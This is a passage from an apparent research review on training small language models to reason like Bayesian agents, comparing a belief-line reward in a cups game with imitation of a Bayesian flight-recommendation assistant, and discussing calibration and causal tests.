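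Adding a reward for exact belief lines improved the lines of both Qwen3-VL models on the training tasks, but didn't raise accuracy on any model. With this reward, when its line named a single answer, Qwen3-VL 4B answered on 98% of turns where the evidence supported a single answer and 95% of turns where it didn't. When trained on actions alone, it answered on 66% and 32% of such turns. This version seems to have usefully discounted its own line, or to have used information that the line left out.

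Sin and colleagues conclude that the trained agent acts on its own belief. The figures are consistent with that, but also with an agent that decides to keep looking and then writes a belief line to match. Training adjusts the line and the action together, so they could come to agree more because the line influences the action or because the action influences the line. A direct test would be to edit the line, for example by changing "cups 2, 4" to "cup 4", and see whether the action changes.

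The method also needs a simulator with known rules. The teacher solves every game in the researchers' new benchmark, while the best trained model solves about a third, so models this small could still learn much more from the posterior.

### Learning to imitate a Bayesian reasoner

A simpler way to use an exact posterior is to train a model to copy the decisions that follow from it. Qiu and colleagues trained one of the two flight recommendation models described earlier this way in 2026. It agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on users' true choices. Before training, the original model's agreement was close to the one third expected by chance.

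Copying an assistant's guesses works better than learning from the right answers. Suppose the evidence so far makes flight A the user's true choice in 60% of cases, B in 30% and C in 10%. The true choices then give the model mixed labels for what looks like the same situation, while the assistant recommends A every time. The assistant's consistent labels are easier to learn from. But with enough data, a model trained on the true choices would learn the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are calibrated, while the assistant's labels would push it towards certainty about A. Scoring models by their agreement with the assistant also favours the one trained on its recommendations.

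In the October 2026 follow-up, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that both fine-tuned models were indeed more decisive than the assistant. But the imitator's uncertainty was more Bayesian than the other model's. Its spread of probability over the three flights correlated with the assistant's at 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the other model. This could be because the assistant's recommendation flips between very similar cases when flights are nearly tied, so its labels carry some information about uncertainty after all.

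The imitator's mistakes were also more sensible. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. Both models agreed with the assistant about as often when the same evidence came in a different order, and less often when three of the user's choices were random.

To find out whether the models differed in their beliefs or in how they used them, the researchers copied the imitator's internal beliefs into the other model. Its agreement with the assistant rose, but not to the imitator's level. This fits their earlier finding that the other model's activations held information about the user that it didn't fully use in its recommendations. Imitation therefore seems to have improved both the imitator's beliefs and how it used them to make choices.

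Sin and colleagues' training mainly improved the second, although both methods score only the model's decisions. The tasks may explain the difference. In the cups game, a model can earn most of the reward by learning to keep looking while several answers remain possible. A good flight recommendation depends on how much the user cares about price compared with stops, so a model has to work that out to copy the assistant well.
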